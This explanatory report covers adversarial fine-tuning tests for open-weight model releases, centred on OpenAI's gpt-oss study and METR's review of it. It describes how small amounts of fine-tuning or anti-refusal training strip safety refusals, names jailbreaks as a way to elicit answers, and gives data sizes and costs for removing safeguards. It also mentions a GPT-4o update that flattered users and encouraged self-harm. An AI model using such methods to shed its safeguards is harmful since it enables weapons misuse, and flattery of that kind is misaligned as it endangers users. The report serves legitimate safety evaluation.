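# Adversarial fine-tuning tests as a shared standard for releasing open-weight AI models

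## Why releasing model weights calls for a different safety test

In an adversarial fine-tuning test, the developer of an AI model retrains it as an attacker might, trying to make it as dangerous as possible, and then measures what it can do. OpenAI ran such a test on gpt-oss, a pair of language models that it released in August 2025 for anyone to download. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls the procedure malicious fine-tuning (MFT) and reports that the results, in biology and cybersecurity, contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

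Can a developer's attempt to make its own model dangerous show others whether the weights are safe to publish, and could states require this test before any powerful model is released? *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, July 2025) found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a developer should release an advanced model's weights. A year later, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (lead writers Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, included testing models by deliberately retraining them to be harmful among its priorities and called the practice "currently uncommon in practice". The agenda also estimates that downloadable models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, developers will have to decide within about a year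 whether to publish weights for models with today's leading capabilities.

### Weights, training and refusals

A language model consists largely of numbers called weights, or parameters, which store what it learned in training and determine how it turns an input into an output. The larger gpt-oss model has about 117 billion of them, yet it fits on a single high-end graphics processor (GPU). An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Özcan and colleagues distinguish "open-weight" from "open-source" because developers who publish weights often withhold the training data and code. The weights matter most for misuse, since anyone who has them can adapt the model without the data or code.

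Training happens in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text across an enormous body of writing, and it acquires most of its knowledge there. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller body of data or tasks. The simplest kind of fine-tuning uses example requests paired with the desired answers. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as a search for the change Δθ to the weights θ that makes this sum as small as possible:

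Σ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here sᵢ is a standing instruction, uᵢ a user's request, aᵢ the desired answer, and p the probability that the model gives that answer. Training shifts the weights until the desired answers become likely. This works the same way whatever those answers are, so the method used to train a model to decline a request for a weapon can also train it to comply.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of ready-made answers. The model attempts a task many times, a grader rewards the better attempts, and training makes similar attempts more likely. Refusal training applies such methods to harmful requests so that the model learns to turn them down. A capability evaluation measures how well a model performs a task, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol. A model may refuse a task it is able to do, and refusal training mainly changes whether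 it refuses. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the US government that existing fine-tuning techniques had largely failed to remove the underlying capabilities (CNAS, 2024).

### What a refusal score leaves out

Developers of open-weight models have often estimated harm by reporting how reliably the model refuses unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues see "one key flaw" in this approach: the scores describe the released version, but a determined attacker can modify the model and use the altered version.

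gpt-oss itself shows how far apart the two versions can be. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the larger model between 0.967 and 1.000 in every category of a standard test of disallowed requests, where 1 means no unsafe output at all. When Wallace and colleagues added a further stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance, the refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and the model could keep its performance on general science questions. Refusals can also disguise ability. On one set of written questions about biological threats the released model scored 0.0, because it would not answer. The fine-tuned version went past the human expert baseline on the same questions.

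*Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) had established the general point two years earlier, in October 2023. The researchers fine-tuned eight chat models from five organisations, including Meta's Llama 2, on 100 harmful examples each, which took about one hour on one GPU. They then asked 200 harmful questions from categories that the examples had not covered. The original models violated their safety rules on 0% to 25.5% of these questions, and the altered models on 98% to 99.5%. By the paper's count, about 100,000 examples had gone into making Llama 2 safe. Fine-tuning its 13-billion-parameter version on 50 harmful examples raised its violation rate from 0% to 93%, and using 100 raised it to 99.5%. That model's average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning fell only from 55.8 to 55.1. The harmful examples were all in English, but the altered model also answered harmful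 questions in French and Chinese.

Qi and colleagues reached a similar result with a smaller Llama 2 model. They gave it 330 prohibited instructions and measured the share of responses that an automated judge rated at the worst of five levels of harm. The share rose from 0.3% to 50% after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, and to 80% after a hundred. One pass over a popular, harmless set of general instructions also raised the share, to 16.1%, so a user can weaken the safeguards by accident.

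Both experiments mostly measured whether the models would comply with harmful requests. The models were small by today's standards, and their answers to such requests may be useless to someone planning serious harm. But the experiments did show that a developer cannot count on refusals to stay in place.

Qi and colleagues also repeated the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service. Fine-tuning it on ten examples cost less than $0.20 and raised its share of worst-rated responses from 1.8% to 88.8%. Closed models are therefore vulnerable too, but a company that runs the fine-tuning service can respond, and the researchers told OpenAI before they published. In their trials, mixing 100 safe examples into the 100 harmful ones cut the share from 91.8% to 23.0%. A company could add safe examples to every customer's training data, but nobody can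 require this of a person who fine-tunes Llama 2 on a private machine.

### No way to recall or repair a release

OpenAI acknowledges in the gpt-oss model card that it cannot add safeguards to the model or revoke access after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with a closed model, GPT-4o. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then restored the previous version after outside evaluation found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. It could not do the same with the larger gpt-oss model, which was being downloaded over 3 million times a month when the paper was written. A hosting site can make a model much harder to obtain by no longer offering it, but copies already on other people's machines will keep working.

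Besides being unable to recall the model, a developer that releases weights loses control over filtering and monitoring. Companies that serve a closed model usually place filters around it to catch dangerous requests and answers, but a user who runs the model at home can leave them out. The developer also can't see how the model is used. In a comment to the US telecommunications agency NTIA, OpenAI (2024) said that it and Microsoft had detected and disrupted state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been published, the company wrote, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without ever coming into contact with it. Licences are a poor substitute for these controls. Özcan and colleagues point to reports that Chinese military projects used Meta's models although the licence forbade it.

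If a test misses a danger in a closed model, the developer can at least partly correct the mistake later. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this after release, so the test must cover future risks as well as present ones. CNAS observed that better tools may unlock capabilities in weights that are already public. A test result is therefore a forecast of what other people will manage to do with the model, including with methods that do not exist yet.

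Withholding weights also has drawbacks. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1, a strong Chinese open-weight model, with making independent safety research on near-frontier systems possible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that keeping some models closed could hinder open science or concentrate power. A test that fails harmless models would therefore do harm, which is a reason to want a test that is accurate as well as strict.

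### Three questions a test may ask

A test of an open-weight model may examine whether the model refuses harmful requests, whether its safeguards survive modification, or what it could do without them. Developers and critics sometimes misunderstand each other because they have different tests in mind.

Refusal tests take the fewest resources to run. They show how a model responds to people who use it as published, presumably including many casual misusers, but they reveal little about what it would do for someone prepared to retrain it.

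A test of tamper resistance measures how well a model's safeguards withstand deliberate changes to its weights. The tester attacks the safeguards and records how much training, data or money it takes to break them. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so the practical aim is to make the attack burdensome. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts, finds that safeguards are still difficult to evaluate reliably and that their effect against real attackers is uncertain.

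An adversarial fine-tuning test measures what a model could do without its safeguards, so the tester assumes that the attack succeeds. Wallace and colleagues divide the attacker's work into two parts. Anti-refusal training makes the model stop declining requests, and the result is often called a "helpful-only" model. Domain-specific capability training improves the model's skill in a dangerous field. This second kind of training need not be malicious, since fine-tuning for general science or defensive security work can build some of the same skills. Elicitation means drawing out the most that a model can do, through training, tools, prompting or extra computation. If the tester's elicitation stops short of what a real attacker would reach, the model will look safer than it is.

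As long as determined attackers can expect to break a model's safeguards, the decision to release its weights has to depend mainly on what the model can do without them. Llama 2 lost its safeguards after fine-tuning on 100 examples, but that alone doesn't show that Meta should have kept it closed. As late as March 2024, OpenAI wrote that even its own most capable models, which were stronger than Llama 2, did not rate as especially risky. A weak model may be safe to release even if its safeguards are easy to remove. An excellent refusal score may not make a very capable model safe to release, if a modest effort can remove the refusals and leave the capability intact.

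The risk from that capability can be measured in absolute or marginal terms. Absolute risk is the total risk a model poses, regardless of what else is available, while marginal risk is the risk its release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. OpenAI considered both in the gpt-oss model card. It concluded that attackers could not fine-tune the model to the High threshold, the level in the company's Preparedness Framework at which a model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. It also concluded that the release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models as a group.

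The two standards can conflict. If several dangerous models are already public, releasing another of the same strength adds little marginal risk, even though its absolute risk is high. Wallace and colleagues say they gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because a developer can do so little after publishing weights. But one could argue the opposite, that because nobody can undo a release, the total danger from public models deserves at least as much attention as the danger added by the latest one.

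### OpenAI's statement of 2024

In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from smaller versions to the full model, while watching for misuse. In 2020, it kept GPT-3's weights private and sold access through an online service, partly because it could not adjust access to an open model if it turned out to have harmful uses.

President Biden's executive order on AI directed the NTIA to review the risks and benefits of widely available model weights. The agency requested comments in February 2024 and received more than 300 (NTIA, 2024). In its comment of 27 March, OpenAI argued that test conditions should ideally reflect how later users can alter a model. It said a rigorous assessment should therefore cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model", including fine-tuning. It added that it already did some testing of this kind, and cited its study of whether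 GPT-4 could help in creating biological threats.

The comment also said that only developers of highly capable models, those costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more to create, should have to assess catastrophic risk. OpenAI thought testing could consume much of the budget for cheaper models and discourage innovation. It also conceded a difficulty with its own Preparedness Framework, which at the time allowed the company to deploy a High-risk model if safeguards reduced the risk to Medium. A malicious user who has the weights can often remove those safeguards. If an open model proved severely dangerous, the remaining option OpenAI described was to strengthen society's defences, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA or giving operators of critical infrastructure early access for defence.

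In the gpt-oss model card in August 2025, OpenAI quoted the passage on modification as the principle behind its test. The 2024 text had left open what counts as a "reasonable range": how much money and skill to assume an attacker has, which methods to try, and when to stop. OpenAI had to settle these points for the gpt-oss release.

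## How OpenAI tested gpt-oss and what it found

OpenAI assumed a strong attacker, whom Wallace and colleagues describe as having technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect training data on harmful subjects, and a seven-figure US dollar budget for computing time. This attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, so they would have to start from the published weights and train them further.

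A group that could build its own equivalent would gain little from the release, which is presumably why the test leaves it out. But money alone does not separate the two groups. In its model card, OpenAI reports that training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 GPUs. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to about $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum, before counting staff, data and failed experiments. The imagined attacker mostly lacks the expertise to make such a run succeed.

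To simulate this attacker, OpenAI used the reinforcement learning system it uses to train its own reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Few outsiders have anything as good, so in this respect the test was probably harsher than most real attacks. The seven-figure sum applies to the imagined attacker, and Wallace and colleagues do not give the cost of their own runs.

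A model reaches the High threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could manage without it. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their training data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have, and they use the result to estimate an upper bound on what a novice could gain. This seems sensible, because a novice could download a model that a skilled group has retrained and posted online. Many open models already circulate in versions with the refusals removed. In cybersecurity, however, OpenAI expected most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to automate their operations and run more of them.

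The Preparedness Framework also tracks AI self-improvement, but OpenAI did not fine-tune gpt-oss for it. A model reaches High in that category if its effect, measured against how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, equals giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Wallace and colleagues judged that gpt-oss was not close. They also doubted that a little more training would help, since the model had already been trained on many software and research tasks. OpenAI did test the released version and the version without refusals on tasks such as repairing faults in real software and replicating published AI research. The model card reports that two of OpenAI's closed models, o3 and o4-mini, still did best on these tests. Their lead was sometimes small, and on programming changes taken from OpenAI's own work, gpt-oss came within two points of o4-mini. The case for leaving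 self-improvement out of the fine-tuning therefore depends mainly on how far all of these models were from High.

OpenAI did all the fine-tuning on a copy of the larger model saved shortly before training ended. Wallace and colleagues say this copy has similar capabilities to the finished model. OpenAI used the release version for the model card, so the scores in the paper and the model card are not exactly comparable.

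### Removing the refusals

The researchers began with the anti-refusal training that brought the model's refusal rate close to zero. OpenAI had made helpful-only versions of other models this way, most recently of ChatGPT Agent, a closed system from July 2025. The researchers had to adjust the training settings only slightly to preserve the model's general ability. Careless retraining can make a model worse at everything, and testing a damaged model would have given OpenAI a poor idea of what a careful attacker could achieve.

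Wallace and colleagues report this version's results separately from those of the models they later trained in biology and cybersecurity, so readers can see how much of each gain came from compliance alone.

### Training for biology

To raise the model's ability in biology, OpenAI concentrated on web browsing. gpt-oss could already use a browser, but the researchers gave it more practice because the company's earlier work had found that browsing substantially raises scores on biological risk tests. During a training attempt, the model could reason, search the web, read the results and reason again before answering.

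The training tasks included public sets of biology and chemistry questions as well as OpenAI's own sets. One of OpenAI's sets covered tacit knowledge, the practical skills people learn in the lab and seldom write down. OpenAI made it with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work. The researchers also reused browsing tasks from the training of Deep Research, OpenAI's web research tool, and mixed in the anti-refusal data.

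In early trials, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the written procedures for experiments. The researchers therefore had o3 insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to identify them. A real attacker looking for the model's weakest point might well do the same.

Nobody can safely measure how much a model helps someone to make a biological weapon by letting them try. OpenAI relied mostly on proxy evaluations, which are harmless or partial tasks whose scores stand in for the dangerous ability. Four of them carried most of the biology assessment:

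- Gryphon Free Response asks for long written answers about the five stages of creating a biological threat, from the idea to the release. Another AI model marks the answers against a detailed key. The approximate expert baseline is 20%.
- Tacit Knowledge consists of multiple-choice questions on the same five stages. Answering them may require hands-on experience or knowing people in the field. Taking the answer that most experts chose for each question gives a baseline of 80%, while an individual expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%.
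- ProtocolQA contains 108 short-answer questions about serious errors in published protocols. Nineteen scientists with PhDs supplied the baseline of 54%, and their median score was 42%.
- TroubleshootingBench uses 52 protocols that scientists had carried out in their own laboratories and that nobody can find online. The scientists described a mistake and its outcome, and the model has to work out what went wrong. Twelve experts with PhDs took the test, and the 80th-percentile score was 36.4%.

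OpenAI describes the 54% baseline for ProtocolQA inconsistently. Wallace and colleagues call it the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, while the model card calls it the experts' consensus score. The fine-tuned model scored well below 54%.

OpenAI added TroubleshootingBench, a new benchmark, after outside reviewers, including the AI evaluation organisation METR (2025), recommended changes to the test. Published protocols may appear in a model's training data or in a web search, so a model can sometimes give the right answer without understanding the error. OpenAI therefore blocked certain websites during the ProtocolQA test, used a classifier to flag signs of cheating, and had people review every flagged attempt.

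### What changed in the biology scores

The table shows the percentages Wallace and colleagues report for gpt-oss at each stage, for o3 with its refusals removed, and for the best of three rival open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking).

| Evaluation | gpt-oss before fine-tuning | Refusals removed | Browsing added | Biology training added | Best rival open model | o3 | Expert baseline |
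|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | 0.0 | 62.5 | 66.9 | 71.5 | 76.8 (Qwen3 Thinking) | 72.0 | about 20 |
| Tacit Knowledge | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) | 76.9 | 80 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 23.8 (DeepSeek R1-0528) | 39.2 | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 | 18.4 (DeepSeek R1-0528) | 32.2 | 36.4 |

Most of the gain on Gryphon came from removing refusals. This did not help much on the other evaluations, because the original model already answered harmless questions. Browsing then raised the Tacit Knowledge score by 8.4 points. The specialist biology training added 4.6 points on Gryphon and 2.6 on ProtocolQA, but only 1.1 on TroubleshootingBench and 0.3 on Tacit Knowledge.

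Wallace and colleagues had not expected dramatic gains, since gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. They concede that their data may also have been too limited to teach the model much more. The scores don't show which explanation is right, and finding out would take a second team with more data.

The results were weakest on laboratory troubleshooting, the skill the researchers' synthetic data targeted. The ProtocolQA score rose by 1.7 points over the whole procedure, or about two questions out of 108, and the fine-tuned model remained far below even the median expert. Troubleshooting is probably the help that someone with little laboratory experience would need most, because a written plan is of limited use when an experiment fails and the person can't tell why. OpenAI concluded that the model did not meet its indicative thresholds for High on complex protocol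 debugging. It added that gpt-oss cannot process images, so it would be of limited help with laboratory work that depends on seeing the result.

The Gryphon result is more concerning, because the fine-tuned model scored more than three times the expert baseline on questions about planning and carrying out a biological attack. All three rival open models also did so after the researchers used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) and repeated sampling to get answers from them. The result is therefore little reason to single out gpt-oss, but it does show that written knowledge of this kind was already available from public models.

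To test whether more computing power at answer time would improve the model's results, the researchers asked many copies the same question and took the most common answer. Adding copies did not improve the score on Tacit Knowledge or on troubleshooting. This is only one way to use more computing power, though, and it works only where answers are easy to compare.

o3 led or nearly led on all four evaluations. In their text, Wallace and colleagues put the fine-tuned gpt-oss one point ahead of o3 on Tacit Knowledge, but their chart and the model card both put o3 ahead. On ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, o3's lead was 11.0 and 6.5 points.

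### SecureBio's tests

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran further biology evaluations with OpenAI. One tested the knowledge needed to work with particular human pathogens, and another tested basic methods in molecular biology. A third, on problems in virology experiments, used 101 questions that did not require images. Human experts averaged 22% on the original version, which included images. The last evaluation, World-Class Biology, had 70 open questions on subjects that only a few experts know well.

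Across the four tests, the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. OpenAI cautions in the model card that the software connecting DeepSeek's model to the web introduced some uncertainty. That software may account for part of the gap.

SecureBio also gave the models longer tasks, including biological design problems, and had people test them by hand. In these tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than an unmodified DeepSeek R1-0528 but fell short of o3 in "overall reliability and depth". An average over question sets can hide this difference, because errors that lower a model's score by only a few points will still hinder someone who relies on it through weeks of work.

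SecureBio finished its analysis before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out. OpenAI itself compared them with gpt-oss and found them competitive on biology. Newer closed models have advanced further. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* lists a score of about 54% for that OpenAI model on the Virology Capabilities Test. If a developer repeated the gpt-oss comparison today, o3 would no longer be a good measure of the frontier, though it could still serve as a fixed reference point below High.

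### Less biology in the training data

Before the test, OpenAI had also tried to limit the hazardous knowledge in gpt-oss. It removed hazardous material from the pretraining data with filters developed for GPT-4o, and it cut several biology-related datasets to about half their usual weight. If these measures had weakened the model, an attacker might reverse the effect by training it on more biology.

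The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which performs about equally on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and on AIME, a mathematics competition. OpenAI had not cut the biology data for o4-mini in the same way as for gpt-oss. The researchers removed o4-mini's refusals with the same training mixture and tested both models on biology. They expected o4-mini to do better, but the scores were similar.

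Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker may therefore be unable to get quick gains from additional pretraining on biology. The finding also means that halving the data gave little visible protection. Neither conclusion is firm, because o4-mini and gpt-oss are separate models that may differ in more than the amount of biology data. The comparison is also better evidence about the halved datasets than about the hazardous documents OpenAI filtered out. An attacker might still benefit from adding those documents back, and Wallace and colleagues list this as something a stronger test could try.

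### Training for cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained the model on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a competitor must break into a deliberately vulnerable program or system and retrieve hidden text. The 264 training challenges included some from high-school and university competitions and some with no rated level. They covered subjects such as cryptography, web applications and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). The model worked in an isolated computer environment with standard security tools and could also browse the web.

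The researchers kept the professional-level challenges out of training to test the model on problems it had not practised. They decided when to stop training by checking the model on Cybench, a separate public collection of challenges, because a model trained for too long on a small set of problems can get better at those problems and worse at new ones.

Because the challenges come from public competitions, many solutions are online. The researchers had o3 search several times for websites that contained solutions, and they blocked every site it found. They also blocked pages that contained a challenge's hidden text and, in most cases, its name. They saw no instance of the model using the browser to cheat.

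This training had little effect. The score on professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. OpenAI reports in the model card that the trained model scored three percentage points below o3.

The researchers also used five cyber ranges, which are emulated computer networks where the model has to carry out an operation from beginning to end. In one, it has to exploit several weaknesses in an online shop and move between machines. OpenAI rated four of the ranges as easy and one as medium, and it expected that a cybersecurity professional could solve all of them. Without hints, every model scored 0%, including o3. Wallace and colleagues imply that the models had some success when they received a rough plan, but according to the model card, they had none.

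According to Wallace and colleagues, a high score on these tests would not prove that a model had reached High, but a low score strongly suggests that it lacks the skills to attack systems on its own. The zeros are evidence that the models lack those skills. But when every model scores zero, the test can't show whether fine-tuning brought gpt-oss closer to success, or how much closer o3 is.

### Why the cyber training helped so little

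Ending refusals and adding the browser, which had produced most of the improvement in biology, did not help in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so training it to comply could not improve its results. The trained model did not try the browser in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%.

Most of the remaining failures had little to do with security knowledge. The model spent too long on slow commands, mishandled the time limits on its tools, called the tools incorrectly, and abandoned promising approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that training on security challenges failed to fix these problems, since the model had already had extensive general training in using tools. But better software around the model might prevent some of these failures by keeping track of time or catching badly formed commands,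 so the flat result is weaker evidence of a limit on the model's abilities than it first appears.

As alternatives, the researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful solutions from a forerunner of o3, then on the same solutions after gpt-oss had reworded them. In another trial, the model proposed several next steps at each point and chose the best. None of these methods added more than four percentage points, and none would have brought gpt-oss level with o3.

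An attacker can also simply try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated how often the model would need to attempt the professional challenges before it solved 75% of them at least once. They fitted this formula to the existing scores:

pass@k = 100 · (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here pass@k is the percentage of challenges solved at least once in k attempts, and p is the estimated chance of success on a single attempt. The exponent α is included because repeated attempts often fail for the same reason. If α is 1, the attempts are independent and the formula reduces to the ordinary probability of at least one success. If α is smaller, each further attempt adds less.

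The number of attempts needed depends heavily on the exponent, α. With a hypothetical p of 20%, the model would pass the 75% mark on the seventh attempt if attempts were independent, but would need about 440 attempts if α were 0.3. The fitted curve for gpt-oss gave 367 attempts.

Wallace and colleagues call this a naive estimate, and it probably involves a long extrapolation, since the model card describes 16 attempts per challenge. They are also inconsistent about the target, because in one chart caption they refer to hundreds of attempts to reach a professional level of 50%, not 75%.

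The figure of 367 attempts is more reassuring for some targets than for others. Each failed attempt to break into a live network would risk detection, but someone searching for flaws in open-source code can fail in private as often as they like, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a well-resourced group might find this feasible. For an attacker with the seven-figure budget assumed in the test, several hundred attempts on one valuable target would probably not cost much.

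### Where the test may have fallen short

Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why a real attacker might get more out of the model than they did. Their training sets were fairly small and covered the relevant skills unevenly. The cybersecurity set, for example, had plenty of cryptography but no real-world zero-days, which are flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. Such expert data is hard to collect, and a state's intelligence service might have much more of it.

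They also gave the model only simple tools. Other researchers have improved results by dividing a task among several AI agents or using software to track progress. An attacker could combine gpt-oss with other language models, add specialised security programs, or have another model pick the best of many answers. The failures with time limits and tool calls suggest that some of these methods would help, at least in cybersecurity.

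The method is also limited because reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model can already do, whereas many harmful abilities depend on combining facts about the world. Wallace and colleagues say that further pretraining, including on the documents OpenAI had removed, could produce more harmful capability than they achieved. The comparison with o4-mini is some evidence against a large effect, but they did not test this directly.

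The scores are imprecise even where the elicitation was adequate. Some margins of error span several percentage points, especially in the cybersecurity tests, so a small gap between two models may not reflect a real difference. gpt-oss's rank also varies by evaluation, and most of the evaluations are harmless stand-ins for single steps in a longer process. Wallace and colleagues did not maliciously fine-tune the rival open models, which makes those models look weaker than they could be. The scores also omit factors such as how easy a model is to fine-tune and how often it hallucinates, which may matter more to an attacker than a three-point difference on a benchmark.

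OpenAI published only a general account of the training and kept the altered weights private to avoid giving attackers instructions. The precaution is reasonable, but it means outsiders cannot fully check the results by repeating the work, and must take OpenAI's word that it tried hard enough to make its own model dangerous.

### The decision to release

The first of Wallace and colleagues' two conclusions is that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was, on the whole, less capable than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High in both biology and cybersecurity. This implies that gpt-oss is also below High, as long as OpenAI classified o3 correctly and the evaluations rank models roughly as real misuse would. The margin for error was smaller in biology than in cybersecurity. OpenAI placed all its models well below High in cybersecurity at the time, but it was already treating ChatGPT Agent,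 released less than three weeks before gpt-oss, as High in biology.

OpenAI also concluded that gpt-oss did not substantially advance what open-weight models could do in biology, though it might add a small amount. On Gryphon and Tacit Knowledge, at least one rival came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss or beat it. But on TroubleshootingBench, the evaluation least likely to reward memorised answers, gpt-oss was significantly better than the three rivals even before fine-tuning. The average across the biology tests supports OpenAI's conclusion better than this result does.

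OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and concluded that gpt-oss had stayed below High in both fields. Wallace and colleagues say the final judgement also depends on how people might misuse the model and which safeguards are available. In August 2025 they wrote that their results had contributed to the decision to release. In the version for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, they wrote instead that the results had led them to believe the net new harm was "limited".

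OpenAI's researchers qualified their comparison with other open models. They warned that if each developer releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, the most capable open models could reach High without any single release looking like a large step. They also thought even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. Developers would then need other protections, such as ways to stop people from training a model for certain tasks, and society would need stronger defences against biological and cyber attacks.

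## What outside reviewers said about the gpt-oss test

OpenAI asked outside reviewers to criticise its method before it ran the main experiments on gpt-oss. The reviewers were METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a researcher who has studied whether AI agents can exploit software flaws. OpenAI summarised their advice in the model card when it released the weights in August 2025. At that point the public had only OpenAI's summary. METR published its own account eleven weeks later, on 23 October.

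### What METR saw and what it could comment on

OpenAI gave the reviewers an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the fine-tuning data and tasks, and transcripts from evaluations. The draft's results and the transcripts came from o4-mini, on which OpenAI had tried out the procedure. The reviewers then questioned the researchers in a session that OpenAI says lasted one hour.

The review came early enough that it could still change the experiment. A referee who receives a finished paper can ask for corrections but will seldom get the model retrained on different data. The drawback is that METR saw how the method worked on a different model from the one OpenAI drew its conclusions about. METR later read the published paper to check how OpenAI had handled its advice, but it lists no transcripts from the fine-tuned gpt-oss among its materials.

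OpenAI also limited what the reviewers could recommend. A proposal had to be relevant to catastrophic risk and either improve the elicitation of dangerous capabilities or add evaluations. OpenAI had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. METR calls this scope "intentionally narrow".

The time limit matters because Wallace and colleagues list their limited training data as one of the test's weaknesses. Under the rules, reviewers could not ask for better data if gathering it would take more than about three weeks. A real attacker can keep collecting data for years after the release.

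OpenAI did not ask METR to assess the model's overall capabilities or to say whether publishing the weights was a good idea. Some critics objected to the release itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, wrote that OpenAI had once recognised open releases as irresponsible and had now "caved under various pressures". METR's review is not evidence for or against that charge.

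METR mentions another case that the threat model left out. A biology start-up with more resources than OpenAI's imagined attacker might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and then publish the new weights. Someone with bad intentions could start from those weights. This route seems at least as plausible as a malicious group doing all the training itself, since Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning for ordinary science can also build dangerous skills.

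METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required it to submit its post to OpenAI for review and approval. It says the review did not change its conclusions but did lead to one material edit. METR had mentioned differences between the published paper and the earlier draft when discussing its request for clear criteria for the High threshold. OpenAI asked it to remove the mention because the company treats the content of drafts as confidential. Such rules are common, but this edit concerned the one urgent request that METR considers only partly met. Readers can tell that METR thought some difference between the two versions was relevant, but they can't tell what the difference was.

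### How OpenAI responded to METR's recommendations

METR made 17 recommendations and rated six of them as highly urgent. The table gives its own count of how many OpenAI implemented.

| Type of recommendation | Urgent: implemented / made | All: implemented / made |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 4 / 4 | 5 / 7 |
| Additional evaluations | 1 / 1 | 2 / 6 |
| Mitigations | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Other information | 0 / 1 | 1 / 3 |
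| Total | 5 / 6 | 8 / 17 |

OpenAI implemented most of the recommendations that METR considered urgent but only three of the 11 less urgent ones. Four of the eight it didn't implement were for additional evaluations. METR describes only the urgent recommendations individually, so outsiders can't judge how much those evaluations would have added.

Three of the urgent recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, the test on errors in published laboratory protocols. METR focused on it because o3, which was close to OpenAI's High threshold, had scored above the expert baselines on the other three biology evaluations but not on this one. Much of the case for rating o3 below High, and for rating gpt-oss below High by comparison with o3, therefore seemed to depend on ProtocolQA's 108 questions.

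METR asked for further checks on whether the ProtocolQA scores were robust. It reports that an earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and that OpenAI fixed the faults and reran all the models. OpenAI adds that it confirmed the model never refused these questions and retested o3 with certain websites blocked. The correction made the models look further from expert level. METR was satisfied with the correction but does not say how much the scores fell.

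METR also wanted OpenAI to fine-tune the model on data more like ProtocolQA. OpenAI responded by adding protocols into which o3 had inserted errors. Wallace and colleagues attribute this dataset to their own early trials, whereas OpenAI lists the extra data among the changes it made after outside feedback. Both accounts may be true, but either way, critics can no longer object that OpenAI didn't train the model for the skill it lacked.

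Reviewers also asked for plots showing how scores change as the model gets more computing power at answer time. Wallace and colleagues published several for cybersecurity but only one set for biology, on the multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. METR counts the request as implemented, but the evaluations that mattered most to the verdict, ProtocolQA and the new TroubleshootingBench, have no such plots.

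OpenAI more fully met METR's request for data on which failures came from refusal and which from lack of ability. The paper reports separate results for the version of gpt-oss trained only to comply, so readers can tell the two apart.

The remaining elicitation request was for OpenAI to clarify its assumptions about the computing power, expertise and data of "low-resource actors". METR cites the paper's threat model section as the response. That section describes an attacker with a seven-figure budget and strong technical skills, which gives little indication of what someone with a few thousand dollars could do. OpenAI says in the main text of the model card that it clarified the costs of adversarial fine-tuning, but in an appendix it leaves cost estimates for later. A government would therefore still not know how many people could repeat the attack, and METR was rather generous to count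 this item as done.

### The undisclosed thresholds for High

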